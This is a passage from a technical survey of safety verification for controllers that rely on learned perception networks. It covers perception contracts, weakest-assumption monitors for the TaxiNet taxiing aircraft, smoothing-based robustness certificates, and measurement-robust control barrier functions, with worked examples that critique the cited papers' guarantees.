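A safe label set S is a contract whose allowed predictions depend only on the true label. If l(x) is the true label in state x, the contract is M(x) = S(l(x)). It is correct only if each label in S(l) is safe in every state whose true label is l. A safe label set can therefore be stricter than a contract that can vary between states with the same true label, as a fixed cost matrix was for the windy five-position vehicle.

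Yang and colleagues' car fits the definition if its state includes tyre stiffness. Computing the contract would then show whether the car stays safe when its friction estimate is too low, as they assume in their table. If the state also included traffic, the allowed labels could depend on that too.

### Lane keeping

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) states both conditions under the name "abstraction", which later papers from the same group call a perception contract. The paper studies a simulated electric car whose steering depends on LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in camera images. The car uses LaneNet's output to estimate its distance from the lane centre and its heading error. These predictions are numbers, so M(x) is a disc of allowed estimates.

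The method divides the car's states into as many as 160 cells, covering offsets of up to 1.2 metres and heading errors of up to 15 degrees. In each cell, a linear regression on at least 300 images finds where the network's estimates typically fall, and the disc is centred there to allow for any consistent bias. An optimiser then searches for the estimate nearest the centre that would make the controller violate the requirement from some state in the cell. The method sets the radius just below that distance, so the controller and the plant determine how large the disc can be. A program checker confirmed that the C code of the controller and the vehicle model was correct.

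Hsieh and colleagues then measured how many of the network's estimates fell inside the discs. With the finest division, the share exceeded 90% in several cells but was very low near the lane centre. It was low there because they required that the tracking error never grow from one step to the next.

A contract can be strictest exactly where the car is safest if the designer bases it on an unsuitable requirement, as a simpler controller shows. Suppose the car is y metres from the centre, the network estimates this offset as z, and the controller moves the car back by z/2. If the requirement is that the offset must not grow, then at an offset of 1 metre z must lie between 0 and 4, so the estimate can be wrong by a metre in either direction. At an offset of one centimetre, it can be wrong by only a centimetre. If the car only had to stay within 1.2 metres of the centre, the estimate at one centimetre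 could be wrong by almost 2.4 metres.

The network also scored badly when the car was to one side of the centre and heading back towards it. The controller's error measure adds the offset to the heading error. Here the two cancel, leaving the measure close to zero, so almost any mistake increases it. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that a better requirement would solve this problem. They found a similar pattern in a robot that drives between rows of crops.

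### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

The discs for lane keeping are correct by construction, but the network's estimates may fall outside them. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead starts by fitting the allowed sets to data so that a chosen share of the component's real estimates falls inside them, then tests whether the sets are correct.

To test a contract, the algorithm computes a region for each moment that contains every state the system could reach if perception returned any allowed estimate. If the region always stays within the requirement, the contract is correct. If it lies completely outside at some moment, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If it lies partly outside, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, removes environments in which perception performs badly, fits a new contract and tries again. The result is a contract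 and a range of environments in which it applies.

In the first case study, an aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes or abandon the landing. In the second case study, a drone flies through a series of gates and estimates its position with a particle filter, which compares the camera image with the views expected from many candidate positions.

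| | Landing | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Environment varied | ambient light, angle of the sun | ambient light, fog |
| Estimates inside the contract, fitted data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates inside the contract, simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in accepted environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in rejected environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The algorithm rejects some environments with a low sun and nearly normal ambient light, where glare can hide the runway points from the network. It accepts the same sun in dimmer light, where the sun provides useful illumination. When Li and colleagues allowed a wider range of starting positions for the landing, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated runs from it were unsafe.

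The proof covers a run only if every estimate in it conforms to the contract. The 30 safe landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which about 410 fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per run. The proof therefore probably didn't cover most of these landings, even though they were safe. Only one landing left the region the algorithm had computed, and it still met the requirement.

Li and colleagues use a standard inequality to bound the true share of conforming estimates. With 40,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error, the true share is at most 0.9 percentage points below the measured one. The inequality assumes that the contract was fixed before sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. A designer who wants the stated confidence needs a second set of samples that was not used to fit the contract.

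### Weakest assumptions

A perception contract depends on the set R that the designer picks. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this choice by computing the requirement directly from the safety property, without using any data from the network.

The method models the controller and the plant as a labelled transition system, a finite set of states connected by labelled steps. The relevant labels are the true states that the plant produces and the estimates that the perception component returns. The algorithm has four main stages.

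1. Combine the model with the safety property, so that any violation leads to an error state, and hide every label except the chosen ones.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If a step that perception cannot influence leads from some state to the error state, mark that state as an error too.
3. Make the system deterministic by grouping all the states that the same sequence of labels could lead to. If any state in a group is an error, the whole group counts as one.
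4. Remove the error states and the steps that lead to them, and place no restriction on sequences that the controller and plant can never produce.

The resulting assumption describes all the permitted sequences of estimates. When the labels include both true states and estimates, it is the weakest possible assumption, meaning that a perception component satisfies it if and only if the whole system is safe with that component. This equivalence holds only for the modelled controller and plant, so an inaccurate model gives the wrong assumption.

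### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the algorithm to TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. In the simplest model, the position is left, centre or right, with boundaries 2.7 metres from the line. The heading is left, straight or right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The controller maps the nine possible estimates to only three commands: turn left, go straight and turn right.

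Suppose the aircraft is on the right and heading right. Going straight takes it off the taxiway, and turning right exceeds the permitted angle, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left for three estimates: right and heading right, right and heading straight, and centre and heading right. The algorithm extracts this list as a local specification, a set of acceptable estimates for one true state. The estimate can be wrong in this way about either the position or the heading, but if it is wrong about both (centre and heading straight), the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

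The paper lists TaxiNet's error rates, measured on 11,108 images. One can use these rates to calculate how often the network meets each local specification, treating position and heading errors as independent, as the paper's model does.

| True position, heading | Safe commands | Estimate exactly right | Estimate acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | all | 64.9% | 100% |
| Centre, left | straight, right | 92.1% | 99.8% |
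| Centre, right | straight, left | 49.6% | 89.6% |
| Left, straight | straight, right | 21.5% | 98.6% |
| Left, left | right | 30.5% | 97.1% |
| Right, straight | straight, left | 40.6% | 87.9% |
| Right, right | left | 31.1% | 74.3% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of safety here. The network is about equally accurate in the two most dangerous states, but its estimates are unacceptable in 3% of cases on the left and 26% on the right. A developer improving the system should collect more images from the right side of the taxiway.

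The assumptions stay small as the model becomes finer. The table shows the version that uses only the estimates as labels.

| Position intervals | Possible estimates | States in controller and plant model | States in assumption | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

### Monitoring without the true state

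The assumption could serve as a monitor that stops the aircraft as soon as the estimates violate it. The assumption must then refer only to the estimates, because an aircraft with access to its true state would not need the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that hiding the true states can only make the assumption stricter. The same estimates may be consistent with several true states, and the third stage of the algorithm forbids a sequence of estimates if any of those states leads to an error.

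Suppose an aircraft is heading straight but could be on either side of the taxiway. Turning either way could be unsafe, so the monitor can accept only estimates that make the aircraft go straight. If the side were known, the monitor could also accept estimates that turn the aircraft back towards the centre. If the aircraft could be either on the left heading left or on the right heading right, no command is safe in both cases, so the monitor has to reject every estimate.

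In the TaxiNet model, the monitor can work out the true state from the commands so far, because the modelled aircraft always starts in the same state and responds to each command in exactly one way. This is why each assumption in the table has as many states as the modelled aircraft can reach, which is two fewer than the number of possible estimates.

A real aircraft also moves with the wind, so one strong gust would make the monitor's calculated position wrong. Without wind in the model, a network that always answered "centre, straight" would also satisfy the assumption, like the constant classifier in the windless five-position example. To get a useful requirement, the designer has to include disturbances in the plant model, which makes the monitor stricter.

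Păsăreanu and colleagues tested two versions of the network with the monitor. The aircraft never violated the safety properties, but the probability that the monitor had stopped it approached 1 as the run grew longer. This probability rose more slowly with the more accurate network. With the error rates above, it is about 8% after two estimates. Because the monitor has access to the exact modelled state, it intervenes only when the next command would cause a violation, so these stops are due to the network's errors rather than an overly conservative monitor. The guarantee also assumes that the aircraft can stop safely whenever the monitor intervenes.

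### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Instead of stopping, a controller can allow for the uncertainty in an estimate. It can use the contract in reverse, because this doesn't require knowing the true state. The preimage of an estimate y is the set of all states x for which y lies in M(x). If the component conforms to the contract, the true state is in the preimage. For a contract built from safe label sets, the preimage of a label contains the states whose true labels are in that label's reverse safe set.

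Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, have the controller act as if the car were in the riskiest state in the preimage. They prove that the system then stays in R if the component conforms to its contract. Their theorem doesn't require the contract to be correct. This is essential because a component that conforms to a correct contract is safe without the adjustment.

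The theorem requires a measure of risk under which any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Distance to the vehicle ahead has this property if nobody is following, because braking hard enough to avoid a vehicle 10 metres away also avoids one at 20 metres. Position in a lane does not, because a car at the left edge has to steer right and a car at the right edge has to steer left. Whichever edge the designer ranks as riskier, the action that is safe there is unsafe at the other. No measure of risk therefore works for both edges, and the theorem does not cover a preimage that includes both.

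Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator on 54 cruise-control scenarios, which combined three tracks, six types of weather and three steering controllers. The car used one network to detect the vehicle ahead and LaneNet to find its lane. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With the networks, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The other 45, in deliberately extreme fog and rain, ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of these 45 runs (73%) safe and did not disrupt the nine already safe runs.

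The 33 corrected runs that recovered took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, and none took more than 5.2% longer. The average excludes the failed runs because they have no finishing time. A rule that made the car stop whenever it was uncertain would have been much slower.

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to a lack of conformance. They trained a network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates to predict the preimage, rather than calculating it from a contract. On new data, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In each failed run, the true state was outside the set at some point.

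This is probably not the whole explanation, because the safe runs likely included such moments too. The results also differ between the controllers, although all three used the same networks and predicted sets. The method recovered all 15 unsafe runs with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third. Some controllers may be less affected by a wrong set, or may keep the car in states where the sets are more accurate.

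### Inverse perception contracts

An inverse perception contract maps an estimate directly to a set that should contain the true value. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) train a small network to output this set as an ellipsoid. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value and ellipsoids that are too large, since an enormous one would always contain the true value but be useless to the controller.

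They used it to land a real drone on a pad, with a tolerance of 5 centimetres to each side. The drone estimates the pad's position from a printed marker, using conventional software rather than a learned component. The estimates are often wrong, mainly because the camera image lags behind the system that tracks the drone. If the ellipsoid fits within the tolerance, the drone lands at its centre. Otherwise, it flies to the edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a drone that relied on its first estimate failed in nine.

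Measuring again doesn't require ranking states by risk, so it also works when the pad could be on either side. However, it takes time, which a hovering drone has but a car approaching a bend may not. Sun and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees a new measurement will be more accurate than the last.

### Proving correctness and testing conformance

One objection to all these methods is that they prove only correctness, which is the easier half because engineers know how to model the controller and the plant. Conformance depends on the network and everything that can appear in front of a camera, and these studies only tested it on data.

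Test results can also stop holding when conditions change. When Sun and colleagues increased the delay of the drone's camera, the share of ellipsoids that missed the true position rose from 0.19% to 11.05%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the conditions in use have the same distribution as the samples. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share of conforming estimates as a probability of safety, because nobody knows how the test images relate to the ones the car will encounter.

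A contract is still useful without a proof of conformance. It replaces a general demand for accuracy with a test that an engineer can run on a single image with a known true state, and it shows which failures matter. In the TaxiNet example, it reveals a weakness on one side of the taxiway that the accuracy figures don't show. A monitor checks the estimates during operation, and the aircraft stops if the network breaks the assumption. Poor conformance then makes the system less available rather than unsafe, but only if stopping is safe and the plant model includes the real disturbances.

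Tests on random samples are particularly weak evidence of robustness to an attacker, since random sampling rarely finds the small perturbations that change a prediction. A robustness certificate could cover every perturbation up to a size ε. For a test image taken in a known state x, it would only have to guarantee that the label stays within M(x) under these perturbations. With randomized smoothing, the safe-set formula gives this guarantee if M(x) replaces the safe set and the clean label lies in M(x).

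Each successful test then covers every perturbation of that image up to size ε. If 92% of 40,000 fresh images pass, we can be 99.9% confident that at least 91% of all images from the same distribution conform under any such perturbation, ignoring the small chance of error in each certificate. This result would still be statistical across natural images, but it would cover the worst-case perturbation.

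Certificates could prove conformance for a range of states if the certified regions overlapped. Suppose, as before, that moving a car sideways by a centimetre changes the image by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and that every certified radius is 0.69. Each image then covers about 1.4 centimetres on either side of the car's position, so about 110 images cover a lane three metres wide. Certificates for M(x) can extend this cover across a decision boundary if the contract allows both labels there, but certificates of prediction invariance cannot, because the prediction changes at the boundary.

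Each additional factor multiplies the number of images required. If heading, brightness and the angle of the sun each required a hundred steps, covering the lane would take about 110 million images. The designer would also have to know how fast the image can change with each factor, which is hard to establish outside a simulator. For changes of weather or scenery, sampling seems likely to remain the main evidence.

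During operation, a controller could use a certificate and a contract together to determine which states the system might be in. Given a bound on the perturbation, the certificate shows which labels the classifier might have given the clean image. The contract shows which states are consistent with each of those labels, allowing for the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The controller then needs an action that is safe in all of these states. For example, if the certificate leaves "sunny" and "rain" as possible labels, the car has to consider every road that the classifier might label as either, including a snowy road if the classifier sometimes mistakes snow for rain.

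## Numerical predictions and the error a controller can absorb

Some learned components, such as the lane-finding network LaneNet, give the controller numbers instead of labels. Almost any change to an image changes these numbers at least slightly, so prediction invariance is not a sensible requirement. A designer can instead limit how far the prediction may move, or how far it may be from the true value. The controller then has to act safely for every value within that limit.

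### Percentile smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapted randomized smoothing to numerical predictions. The method was developed for object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes around objects. Like ordinary smoothing, it adds noise of standard deviation σ to the input, but it returns the median prediction instead of the most frequent label.

Let h_p(x) be the value that a share p of the predictions on noisy copies of x do not exceed, so that h_0.5(x) is the median. For every perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm below ε,

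h_a(x) ≤ h_0.5(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), where a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ).

Suppose a network estimates cornering stiffness directly from an image of heavy rain. Its predictions over the noisy copies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50,000 newtons per radian and a standard deviation of 4,000. If σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.25, a is 0.31 and b is 0.69. The percentiles at a and b lie half a standard deviation below and above the mean, so the median stays between 48,000 and 52,000.

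The proof treats "at most 52,000" as a label. On the clean image, this label has a probability of 0.69, and Φ⁻¹(0.69) is 0.5. The Lipschitz bound for smoothed classifiers implies that a perturbation of size ε can lower this value by at most ε/σ, which is also 0.5. At least half of the noisy copies therefore still yield predictions of at most 52,000, so the median prediction cannot exceed 52,000. The lower limit follows in the same way.

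Chiang and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme predictions can change the mean a lot. A bound on the mean therefore requires limits on the network's output. In the same example, if the output always lies between 20,000 and 120,000, their bound for the mean gives an interval from about 35,300 to 69,000.

The median can still jump, just as a classifier's label can change for an image near its decision boundary. If 60% of the noisy copies give 30,000 and 40% give 100,000, the median is 30,000 but the 69th percentile is 100,000, so the interval includes both.

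The percentiles must be estimated from a finite sample, which limits ε. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies per image and required 99.999% confidence in each limit. With these settings, even the largest of the 2,000 predictions is a valid upper limit only for percentiles up to about the 99.4th, so the certified upper limit is infinite for any ε above about 2.5σ.

Smoothing also made their detector much less accurate. They used an existing detector, YOLOv3, without retraining it, and its average precision, a score that penalises both missed objects and false detections, fell from 48.7% to about 32%. The score guaranteed for perturbations up to 0.36 was only about 4%. However, an actual attack of this size reduced the share of objects that the smoothed detector found by only 1.1%, so the guarantee is probably very pessimistic.

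### A guarantee for perturbations of any size

Yang and colleagues use percentile smoothing in a second version of their car, which predicts the stiffness as a number. They assume that the smoothed prediction for the clean image is within β of the true stiffness. The controller receives an interval from the smaller of h_a(x) and h_0.5(x) − β to the larger of h_b(x) and h_0.5(x) + β. By their theorem, the controller is then robust to every perturbation up to ε, for any ε.

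The theorem has no limit on ε, which they find surprising, but the way they construct the interval explains it. The part that uses β contains the true stiffness whatever the attacker does, because that part depends only on the clean image. The percentiles ensure that the interval also contains the perturbed prediction, which the controller uses as its nominal value. A larger ε only widens the interval.

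In the heavy-rain example, increasing ε from 0.25 to 1.5 widens the percentile interval from 48,000–52,000 to 38,000–62,000. If ε is large enough, the interval contains every value the network can return, so the camera gives the controller no useful information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a large ε degrades performance and may make the vehicle stop, since a speed of zero always satisfies the controller's limits.

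A more serious problem is that the theorem, like the safe-set radius, starts from the clean image. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a snowy road so that nearly every noisy copy gives a prediction close to 100,000, although the true stiffness is 30,000. If the car applies the theorem's formula to the altered image with an ε or β that is too small, it gets an interval around 100,000 that excludes the true value.

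### The interval a car can compute while driving

Yang and colleagues do not give an interval for the received image, but one can derive it from the percentile formula. Let x′ = x + δ be the received image. The clean image x is within ε of x′, so the formula also applies in the opposite direction:

h_a(x′) ≤ h_0.5(x) ≤ h_b(x′).

The true stiffness y is within β of h_0.5(x), which gives

h_a(x′) − β ≤ y ≤ h_b(x′) + β.

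This interval extends the percentile interval by β at both ends, whereas the theorem uses the wider of the percentile interval and the median plus or minus β. Suppose the received image has a percentile interval of 48,000 to 52,000 around a median of 50,000, and β is 3,000. The theorem would give 47,000 to 53,000. But the clean median could be 48,200 and the true stiffness 45,500, which is outside that interval. Extending the percentile interval by β gives 45,000 to 55,000, which includes the true stiffness.

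The derived interval is valid only if no perturbation exceeds ε and β holds for every clean image. Yang and colleagues report their network's mean squared error, but an average does not limit the largest error.

The training data also sets a minimum for β. The network's training target is the middle of each class's stiffness range, so the target for every sunny image is 100,000, although the true value may be anywhere from 80,000 to 120,000. Even a network that always predicted its target exactly would need a β of 20,000 on sunny roads and 10,000 in heavy rain. With a β of 10,000, the interval in the example is 38,000 to 62,000, which is wider than the range of 40,000 to 60,000 that the label "heavy rain" would have given the controller.

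### Speed and instability

Yang and colleagues tested the numerical version on the same three datasets as the classifier. The table gives the measured instability and the speed the controller selected. The ranges cover noise levels from 0.25 to 1.0.

| | Carla | RTK | RobotCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, original network, no attack | 16.82 | 16.01 | 16.03 |
| Instability, original network, attack | 200 | 200 | 200 |
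| Instability, smoothed network, attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speed, smoothed network, attack | 16.65–16.79 | 15.83–15.97 | 15.89–16.00 |
| Speed, original classifier, no attack | 29.42 | 28.45 | 28.46 |

Smoothing removed all the measured instability and reduced the speed by at most about 1% compared with the unattacked numerical system. The numerical system drove at little more than half the speed of the classifier system even without smoothing or an attack, so the certificate is not the reason for the low speed.

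The smoothed classifier, by contrast, had an instability of 6 to 29 under attack. The difference could be due to an interval that contains the true stiffness, or to the lower speed, which strengthens the tyres' damping. A fair comparison would run both systems at the same speed.

It is also unclear whether the intervals were valid certificates, because Yang and colleagues don't report their widths or the ε used. If the attack had an ℓ2 size of 1.0, as seems likely for the classifier experiments, ε had to be at least 1.0. At a noise level of 0.25, the upper limit is then the 99.997th percentile. Bounding this percentile with a 0.1% chance of error takes more than 200,000 noisy copies of each image.

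### A margin for error in a barrier function

Yang and colleagues' controller accepts an interval for a property of the road. Other controllers have to allow for errors in the estimate of the state itself, such as the car's position. If such a controller uses a barrier function h, it can check the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh only at the estimated state.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin to the condition. Suppose the estimate ŝ differs from the true state by at most e. For an action u, write dh/dt as D + Eu, where D is the rate at which h changes without any action and E is the effect of the action. The controller may then take only actions for which

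D(ŝ) + E(ŝ)u − e(L_D + L_h + L_E|u|) ≥ −αh(ŝ).

L_D, L_h and L_E are the Lipschitz constants of D, αh and E. Each constant times e bounds how much its quantity can differ between the estimated state and the true one. The last term grows with the size of the action because a larger action magnifies any error in its predicted effect. An action that meets this condition also meets the ordinary condition at the true state, so the system stays safe.

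In the earlier lane example, with h = 2.25 − s² and α equal to 1 per second, the controller sets the sideways speed directly. Then D is 0, E is −2s, L_E is 2 and L_h is 3. The table compares the speeds permitted when the estimate is perfect and when it is off by up to 10 centimetres.

| Estimated offset (m) | Perfect estimate | Error up to 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | outward at up to 2.0 m/s | outward at up to 1.4 m/s |
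| 1.4 | outward at up to 0.1 m/s | inward at 0.004 m/s or more |
| 1.5 | no outward movement | inward at 0.11 m/s or more |

### When no action is left

If the error is too large, no action meets the condition. Dean and colleagues show that an action exists as long as e is below the larger of two limits, |E(ŝ)|/L_E and (D(ŝ) + αh(ŝ))/(L_D + L_h). In the lane, these limits are |ŝ| and (2.25 − ŝ²)/3. The larger of the two is smallest at an offset of 0.62 metres, where both equal 0.62, so the controller always has an action if the error is below 0.62 metres.

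The margin can rule out safe actions. Suppose the estimated offset is 0.62 metres and the error is at most 0.7 metres. The car is then between 0.08 metres on one side of the centre and 1.32 metres on the other, so it is inside the lane and could safely stay where it is. But no action meets the condition, not even a sideways speed of zero, because the condition uses the same constant L_h at every position, and L_h reflects how steeply h changes at the edge of the lane, where it is steepest.

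To guarantee in advance that an action always exists, a designer has to consider every estimate that a given true state could produce. Dean and colleagues show that it is enough to halve both limits and apply them to the true state. In the lane, the component's error then has to stay below 0.31 metres at an offset of 0.62, but it could be as large as 0.75 at the edge.

The edge allows more error because the calculation puts no limit on the car's speed. If the estimate establishes which side the car is on, the controller can always move it inward fast enough. If the sideways speed cannot exceed 0.5 metres per second, the largest error that still leaves an action available is 0.75 metres when the estimate is at the centre and 0.375 metres when it is at the edge.

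Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, also argue that estimates need to be more accurate near the boundary of the safe set. They train a controller and a barrier function together so that each action is safe for a whole set of possible states, which a statistical model computes from the perceived state. If the set is too large for any action to be safe, the method collects more data around that state and tries again. It can still fail if perception gives nearly the same output for very different states, in which case it returns the states that caused the failure. The sets have a confidence level of 95% for each state separately, so they do not guarantee that a whole run is safe.

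Dean and colleagues suggest a simpler solution for practical use, which is to let the controller violate the condition but penalize violations heavily to keep them as small as possible. The controller can then always find an action. The safety guarantee no longer holds in full, but a small violation has only a limited effect on safety.

Dean and colleagues tested the margin on a simulated Segway, with limits on how far and how fast it could tilt. When they shifted the measured tilt by a constant 0.2, an ordinary barrier function let the Segway leave the safe set, while the version with the margin kept it inside. The results were the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated position and tilt. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem does not quite cover that run. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from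 slopes between grid points, which can make the margin too small.

### Error that grows with the state

A barrier function guarantees safety, but designers also want to know how much error a controller can tolerate before it becomes unstable. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) studies controllers that rely on learned perception in linear systems, where stability is the main concern. A simple calculation for a car in a lane, not taken from the paper, illustrates the problem.

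Let s be the car's offset from the centre and suppose that perception estimates it with an error of at most c + γ|s|. The constant c covers errors that occur everywhere, and γ is the rate at which the error grows with the offset. This growth is plausible if most training images come from near the centre. At each step, the controller moves the car back by k times the estimate, with k between 0 and 2, so the new offset satisfies

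|s(t+1)| ≤ (|1 − k| + kγ)|s(t)| + kc.

The offset stays bounded if |1 − k| + kγ < 1. This is equivalent to γG < 1, where G = k/(1 − |1 − k|) is the loop's gain, the factor by which a constant error can increase the final offset. The offset then settles within Gc/(1 − γG) of the centre.

If k is 0.5, the gain is 1, so γ must be below 1. With c = 0.1 metres and γ = 0.2, the car ends up within 12.5 centimetres of the centre. If k is 1.5, the controller overcorrects and the gain rises to 3, so γ must be below one third. The same perception component can therefore be accurate enough for a gentle controller but not for an aggressive one.

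The constant part of the error cannot make this system unstable, however large it is, but it shifts where the car settles. The part that grows with distance from the centre can make the car diverge even if perception is perfect at the centre.

Meeting the gain condition also doesn't guarantee safety. With k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the system is stable, but the bound on the offset is 2 metres. If perception always underestimates the offset by the full permitted amount, the car gradually drifts out to 2 metres and leaves its lane.

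### Filtering actions under attack

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) combines a certified interval with a safety filter, a component that replaces the controller's action when it could be unsafe. For each observation, a verification tool computes limits on the network's state estimate over all perturbations up to a given size. GUARDIAN then widens this range at both ends by the network's largest error on clean inputs. The resulting interval has the same form as the one derived above for Yang and colleagues' car, but the limits come from analyzing the network's layers instead of from noisy samples.

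The filter uses a function V that the designer computes in advance. V is zero or higher at a state if some sequence of actions keeps the system safe from there, even under the worst disturbances. The filter accepts the controller's action if V stays at zero or higher after the next step for every state in the interval. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the highest worst-case value of V.

The proof relies on two main assumptions. Near the boundary of the safe set, pushing in one direction must be safe for every state the system might be in, and the interval must be small enough for such a direction to exist. An aircraft that might be at either edge of a runway violates the second. The designer can check the first assumption in advance, but the second only during operation. The proof also covers only systems that have a single control input or separate into parts that each have one.

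Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a network that estimated its position from camera images. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway during an attack that otherwise steered it off. When the interval briefly extended beyond the runway's edge, the filter responded with the sharpest possible right turn. All 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the intervals remained safe. Each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute, well within the aircraft's time step of 0.1 seconds.

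In a second test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. An attack of the same size caused larger errors when three of the landmarks formed a triangle than when all four formed a square, especially in some parts of the area. The computed intervals were wider in those parts, so the filter kept the vehicle further from the boundary. A fixed error bound would have to use the largest error at every position.

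Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with measurement-robust barrier functions on a system with one state variable. GUARDIAN let the system move closer to the limits of the safe set. When they doubled the size of the perturbation, the barrier function sometimes failed to find an admissible action, while GUARDIAN kept the system safe. They designed this example with a sensor that is much more sensitive at one end of its range, so the advantage may be smaller on other systems. Unlike the barrier function, GUARDIAN requires computing V, usually on a grid over all states. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

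### Margins for unfamiliar inputs

GUARDIAN covers bounded perturbations, but it assumes that the network's error on clean inputs never exceeds a known limit. The error may exceed this limit when an input is unlike the training data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) adjusts the margin of a measurement-robust barrier function according to how unfamiliar each input appears.

The method computes an uncertainty score for every input. It finds the largest ratio of actual error to score on a set of familiar inputs with known true states. During operation, it multiplies this ratio by the current score to get the margin. In one experiment, the ratio for distance was 0.037 metres per unit of score and the average score on familiar inputs was 4.3, which gives a margin of about 0.16 metres. Unfamiliar inputs had scores about 2.5 times as high, so the margin increased to about 0.4 metres.

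In this experiment, a simulated car had to drive around an obstacle that it detected with a laser scanner. Yun and Azizan trained the network on small round obstacles and then tested it on large squares, triangles and stars. They compared two ways to compute the score. SCOD measures how differently an input affects a single network than the training data does, while an ensemble measures how much five separately trained networks disagree.

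| 1,000 runs with unfamiliar obstacles | Ordinary barrier function | ATOM-CBF with SCOD | ATOM-CBF with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| True distance inside the predicted interval | – | 20.6% | 70.3% |

Both versions prevented all collisions, but the ensemble's scores rose so sharply on unfamiliar obstacles that the car usually got stuck. A score that is better at recognising unfamiliar inputs can therefore make the controller less useful. In a second simulation, a four-legged robot approached a cube in thick fog under a controller designed to cause a collision. The ordinary barrier function failed in 97 of 100 trials and ATOM-CBF in none. The robot had no goal to reach, so this test doesn't show how much the larger margin restricted it.

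These results do not show that the margins were large enough. With SCOD, the true distance was inside the predicted interval only about a fifth of the time, so Dean and colleagues' theorem cannot explain why the car was safe. The barrier function depends on distance and direction, and the car may have stayed safe because it had already turned away from the obstacle. Yun and Azizan describe their safety assurances as empirical. With no collisions in 1,000 runs, the true collision rate is probably below 0.3%, but this estimate applies only to obstacles and starting positions like those in the test.

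The calibration also leaves out some difficult cases. Before calculating the ratio, Yun and Azizan remove inputs whose scores are far from the average, because an input with a low score and a noticeable error would make the ratio very large. When they kept nearly all of these inputs, the ratio for distance more than doubled and the car reached its goal in only 28.3% of runs. But when an input has a low score and a noticeable error, the score gives little indication that the network is wrong. An attacker would look for such inputs, and Yun and Azizan did not test the method against attacks.

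## From single predictions to whole runs

At thirty frames per second, a one-minute drive contains 1,800 predictions, and most of the guarantees described so far apply to one prediction at a time. A single-step guarantee covers the whole drive only if each step leaves the system in a state where the guarantee applies again. A correct perception contract has this property because it keeps the next state inside the set the contract was written for. Neither a certified radius nor a 99% success rate on test images has it.

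### How permitted errors add up

Whether a prediction error is dangerous depends on the control loop that uses the prediction. Suppose a car estimates its sideways speed from camera images and steers to bring the estimate to zero. Even if every estimate is within 2 centimetres per second of the true speed, the car can drift a metre in 50 seconds. If the car also measured its distance from the lane centre, it would steer back and undo the drift.

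Each action also changes the next input. A classifier might mislabel 1% of images taken near the centre of the lane and 20% of those taken near the edge. One mistake moves the car outward, where further mistakes are more likely. A test set recorded by a careful human driver would contain few images from the edge, so the classifier's error rate on it would be close to 1%.

An attacker can do more harm by choosing when to cause errors. Suppose a car leaves the road only after three wrong labels in a row, and an attacker can alter three of the next 500 frames. An attacker who has to choose the frames in advance must guess when the car will be near the edge, while one who watches the car can wait for a gust of wind to push it there.

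### Open-loop properties of ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, for which *DeepSafe* certified safe regions, have long been a standard test for verification tools. Most of the properties researchers check are open-loop. Each specifies a range of inputs and the advisories a network may or may not give for them.

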